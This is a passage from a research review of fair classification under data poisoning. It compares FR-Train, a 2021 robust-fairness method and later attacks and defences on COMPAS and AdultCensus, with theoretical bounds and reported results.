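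Roh and colleagues suspected that FR-Train owed its advantage to the clean validation set, and their tests support this. When the validation set was as noisy as the training data, FR-Train's accuracy fell to 50.2%, and cleaning that set with ITLM raised accuracy only to 53.1%. They conclude that the 2021 method is comparable to FR-Train when no clean data exist. That is reasonable, but on COMPAS both methods learned little. Training an ordinary classifier on the 384 clean examples alone would be a useful further test. If it also reached about 62%, the trusted labels would explain FR-Train's result better than its adversarial design does.

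### Limits of the method

The 2021 method has no convergence proof. Roh and colleagues expect it to converge under reasonable conditions, because ITLM and FairBatch each converge under certain assumptions and they had no trouble with convergence in their experiments. If it doesn't converge, they suggest averaging the predictions from the last few epochs. They tested the method only on false labels, not altered features, though they believe it could extend to those because ITLM can handle some of them.

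The experiments also assumed that the clean ratio τ was known, which the researchers could do because they had flipped the labels themselves. A lender with old loan records would have to estimate it, and Roh and colleagues suggest using cross-validation. Too high an estimate lets false labels through, while too low an estimate discards correct ones. In experiments on image data in *A Gradient-based Approach for Online Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (2023), ITLM coped well with false labels when the assumed ratio was close to the true one, but a mismatch could hurt its performance.

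## How later research used and challenged the two methods

Flipping labels is a limited form of tampering. Someone with access to training data may also be able to change a person's recorded sex or income, or add records of people who don't exist. Later researchers studied these stronger attacks in theory and in experiments, and one group tested FR-Train against them.

### A limit on what any method can guarantee

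In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) proved that if an attacker can rewrite part of the training data, no method can guarantee a classifier close to the best available one. In their model, each example is selected at random with probability α, which is below one half, and the attacker can replace the selected examples with anything, including false features, sensitive attributes and labels. The attacker also knows the training method, the true population and the rest of the data.

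Let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and P₁ the larger group's. For any training method, there is a population and an attacker such that, with probability at least one half, the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions exceeds that of the best available classifier by at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\ 1\right\}$$

The error rate also rises, by at least the smaller of α/(1 − α) and 2P₀P₁. Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help, because neither bound depends on the number of examples. When α is 10%, the bounds are as follows.

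| Smaller group's share | Increase in the gap between groups | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 11 points |
| 20% | 0.35 | 11 points |
| 10% | 0.62 | 11 points |
| 5% | 1 | 9.5 points |

The proof constructs two populations that look identical after the attack. In the lending example, both contain two rare types of applicant, A and B. In the first population, type A applicants are women who repay and type B applicants are men who default. In the second, the types are swapped. The attacker adds false examples of the opposite kind until each type appears to contain equal numbers of repaying women and defaulting men. The lender's data are then the same for both populations, but the right decision is to approve type A in the first and type B in the second. Any method will therefore choose wrongly at least half the time in at least one of the populations. The wrong choice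 approves every man and rejects every woman among the real applicants of these two types. The effect is worse when women are a small group, because the wrongly rejected women then make up a larger share of all women.

An attacker can also increase unfairness without reducing accuracy, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would not notice. In some cases the classifier is as accurate as possible, but the gap between groups is at least α/(2P₀) larger than necessary. That is 0.5 when α is 10% and the smaller group is a tenth of the population.

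These are worst-case results, for populations built to be difficult and a method that must choose between two candidate classifiers, so they don't show how much damage to expect on COMPAS or AdultCensus. Konstantinov and Lampert also proved that, with enough data, minimising errors plus a fairness penalty comes within a constant factor of the limit. Against the worst attacks, a more elaborate method that uses only the corrupted data can therefore do better by at most a constant factor.

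Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about accuracy by allowing random decisions. Their classifier ignores the records of some randomly chosen applicants and approves each of them with a fixed probability. This lets it adjust each group's approval rate slightly instead of switching to a very different rule. Under demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is then at most proportional to α, which is the best possible even without a fairness requirement. An attacker can badly distort the apparent approval rate of a small group, but correcting for this changes few decisions.

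Under equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, the loss can grow with the square root of α. Under equalized odds, one of the 2021 method's two fairness goals, the loss for some populations doesn't shrink towards zero as α does, even with randomness. All these results are for classifiers that look fair on the corrupted data, so the true approval rates may still be unequal.

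### Why trusted data matter

Konstantinov and Lampert's limit assumes that the learner has only one dataset, whose quality is unknown. They cite FR-Train as evidence that a small trusted dataset can greatly improve results. In their construction, such a dataset would show whether type A applicants are women who repay or men who default, and therefore which population is real.

The clean set has to be large enough to include the rare types, though. With α at 10%, the two rare types make up about 11% of applicants, so a clean set of 200 would contain about 22 of them. With α at 1%, it would contain about two, and roughly one such set in eight would contain none. The theorem doesn't apply to FR-Train, but FR-Train may still use the clean examples poorly.

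The 2021 method has no such protection if an attacker can replace whole examples. The data are the same whichever population is real, so the losses are too, and choosing low-loss examples can't distinguish the two populations. The theorem doesn't directly cover label flipping, because its attacker also changes features and sensitive attributes. But the attackers in the lab's experiments had a different advantage, because they could choose which labels to flip. Such an attacker could hide whether one type of applicant repays by flipping half of that type's labels.

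Several sources of data, such as a lender's branches, can make up for the lack of a trusted set. *FLEA* (2021) describes a filter that compares every pair of sources and discards those on which a classifier's measured accuracy or fairness could differ greatly from that on most of the others. If more than half the sources are clean and each is large enough, the remaining data give reliable estimates of accuracy and fairness. This guarantee is lost if the lender merges the sources before filtering.

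### Attacks that exploit fairness training

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, attacked two older methods that enforce equalized odds. In one version of the attack, they added only real people's records with correct labels, chosen to do the most harm. The table shows the results on COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute and added examples equal to 10% of the clean training data. For each true label, the groups' error rates on clean test data differ by some amount, and the table reports the larger of these two differences.

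| Classifier | No attack | Random examples with flipped labels | Real examples chosen to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Fair, training gap of at most 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Exactly fair on training data | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Under attack, the fair classifiers became less fair than the ordinary one and lost more accuracy. When the added examples equalled 20% of the clean data, the fair classifiers were about as accurate as always predicting the same label. The attack placed most of its examples in the smallest combination of group and label, where fairness training gives each one extra weight. These examples had little effect on the ordinary classifier.

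Chang and colleagues moved people whose outcomes were hard to predict out of the training and test data and into the pool available to the attacker, so their figures are not comparable with those of Roh and colleagues. Chang and colleagues also did not test either of the lab's methods. The 2021 method could be vulnerable for the same reason as the older ones, since it too gives more weight to underrepresented groups. But its selection of clean examples might remove the ones the attacker added, because the model fits them poorly even though their labels are correct.

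In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) showed that poisoned data can also make models without fairness training less fair, arguing that many models in use have no such training. On COMPAS, their attack raised the equalized-odds gap of a logistic regression by 0.77, but accuracy fell by 28 percentage points. An older attack raised the gap by 0.67 and reduced accuracy by 13 points. Both attacks added as many poisoned examples as there were real ones, far more corruption than in the lab's experiments. A user who checked accuracy on clean data would very likely notice the drop.

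### An independent test of FR-Train

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks*, designed an attack that inserts whole examples that stay close to genuine ones. They first tried it on AdultCensus against two standard defences that remove suspicious examples. They added examples equal to 10% of the clean data, recording all the added people as women in one test and as men in another. They measured fairness as 1 minus the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, so 1 is perfect.

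Without a defence, a classifier trained for fairness had an accuracy of 81.1% and a fairness of 0.962. Adding "women" reduced its accuracy to 76.8%, and adding "men" reduced its fairness to 0.803. SEVER, a defence that removes examples with an unusual effect on training, kept fairness at about 0.94 in both tests, but accuracy fell from 81.2% to about 77%. A defence that removes examples far from their nearest neighbours did worse, with accuracy falling from 79.4% to 65.5% when "women" were added.

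Xu and colleagues then compared FR-Train with their own defence, Robust Fair Classification (RFC). RFC looks for unusual examples separately within each combination of label and group. It retrains the classifier without each suspicious batch in turn, tests each result on a clean validation set, permanently removes the batch whose absence helps most, and repeats the process. RFC changes which examples the classifier is trained on, as the 2021 method does, but it also relies on trusted data, like FR-Train.

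The table shows accuracy and fairness on AdultCensus. For this comparison, Xu and colleagues used training data with equal numbers of high and low earners, so the accuracies are not directly comparable with the lab's.

| Corruption | No defence | FR-Train | RFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7%, 0.963 | 80.5%, 0.948 | 81.1%, 0.959 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 80.5%, 0.966 | 79.8%, 0.937 | 80.7%, 0.973 |
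| 20% of labels flipped | 80.0%, 0.968 | 78.8%, 0.939 | 79.6%, 0.966 |
| 10% added, all "women" | 76.9%, 0.966 | 76.5%, 0.959 | 80.3%, 0.950 |
| 10% added, all "men" | 79.6%, 0.804 | 76.6%, 0.956 | 80.8%, 0.952 |
| 15% added, all "women" | 68.6%, 0.953 | 72.2%, 0.962 | 80.0%, 0.963 |

FR-Train was designed to handle flipped labels, but it did slightly worse against them than a fair classifier with no defence. It helped more against some of the inserted examples. When the inserted examples were "men", it raised fairness from 0.804 to 0.956 but lowered accuracy by three points. In that test, RFC was about as fair as FR-Train and four points more accurate.

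The label-flipping result is weaker evidence against FR-Train than it looks, because the flips did little damage for FR-Train to repair. On COMPAS, too, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy only from 65.6% to 65.5%. In the lab's experiments, flipping the same share had lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy by about 18 points. The two teams used different fairness goals and sensitive attributes, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Xu and colleagues probably used much less harmful flips.

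FR-Train's clearest weakness on COMPAS was in handling incorrect data about race, the sensitive attribute in this test. When 10% of the race entries were wrong, its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 67.7% without a defence. This result is plausible because both of FR-Train's discriminators rely on that attribute.

RFC's results also warrant some caution because its own designers ran the comparison. They made the test fairer by choosing each competing method's settings based on its performance on clean validation data, but they did not include the 2021 method.

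Roh and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for FR-Train in their own tests on AdultCensus. They reported that it beat the second-best method even at the low end of its results over ten random seeds. But they defined the low end as only half a standard deviation below the average. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about three runs in ten would fall below that point.

Independent tests of either method appear to be few. *FLEA*'s experiments, for example, left out FR-Train because it needs clean validation data. Much of the later literature only cites the methods. *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (2022), co-written by FR-Train's co-developer Kangwook Lee, cites both, and *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) cites the 2021 method. Some newer work on false labels does not address fairness. *Adversarial Training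 for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) trains a classifier against a simulated attacker who repeatedly flips influential labels, but it aims only for accuracy.

### The lab's later work on changing bias

*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), by the same four researchers as FR-Train and the 2021 method, studies data that are correct but out of date because the relationship between group and label has changed since training. The researchers measure this relationship with the ordinary correlation coefficient between the label y and the group z, which is 0 when both groups have the same share of positive labels.

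Suppose the lender's old records match the earlier example, in which 80% of the men and 40% of the women repaid. The correlation between sex and repayment is about 0.41. To approve both groups at the same rate, even a lender that knew exactly who would repay would have to make the wrong decision for at least 20% of applicants. If the repayment rates then change to 65% and 55%, the correlation falls to about 0.10 and the minimum share of wrong decisions falls to 5%. A classifier trained on the old records may therefore give up more accuracy than necessary, and its approval rates may no longer be equal.

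Roh and colleagues proved that, if the overall shares of each label and each group stay the same, a higher correlation means a worse trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. This doesn't have to hold for equalized odds, because a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies it, but they observed the same pattern in experiments with imperfect classifiers.

To solve this, they resample the training data before fairness training begins. They estimate the new correlation from a small number of recent cases and change the proportions of the four combinations of label and group to match. The user can then apply any existing fairness method. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, this step improved both the accuracy and the fairness of existing methods, including FairBatch, and it still worked when the estimate was somewhat wrong.

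The approach keeps the 2021 method's idea of controlling how much of each label and group the classifier sees. Like FR-Train, it needs extra data, but only the labels and sensitive attributes of recent cases. It doesn't try to identify false labels.

Resampling might still reduce the harm done by false labels. Among the ten loan applicants, four of the five men and two of the five women would repay, but the corrupted record shows two repayers in each group. A reliable recent sample would reveal the true rates. Resampling to match them would then cut the combined weight of the three men recorded as defaulters to that of one man. Two of those three labels are false, so the classifier would learn less from the errors, but also less from the man who really did default.
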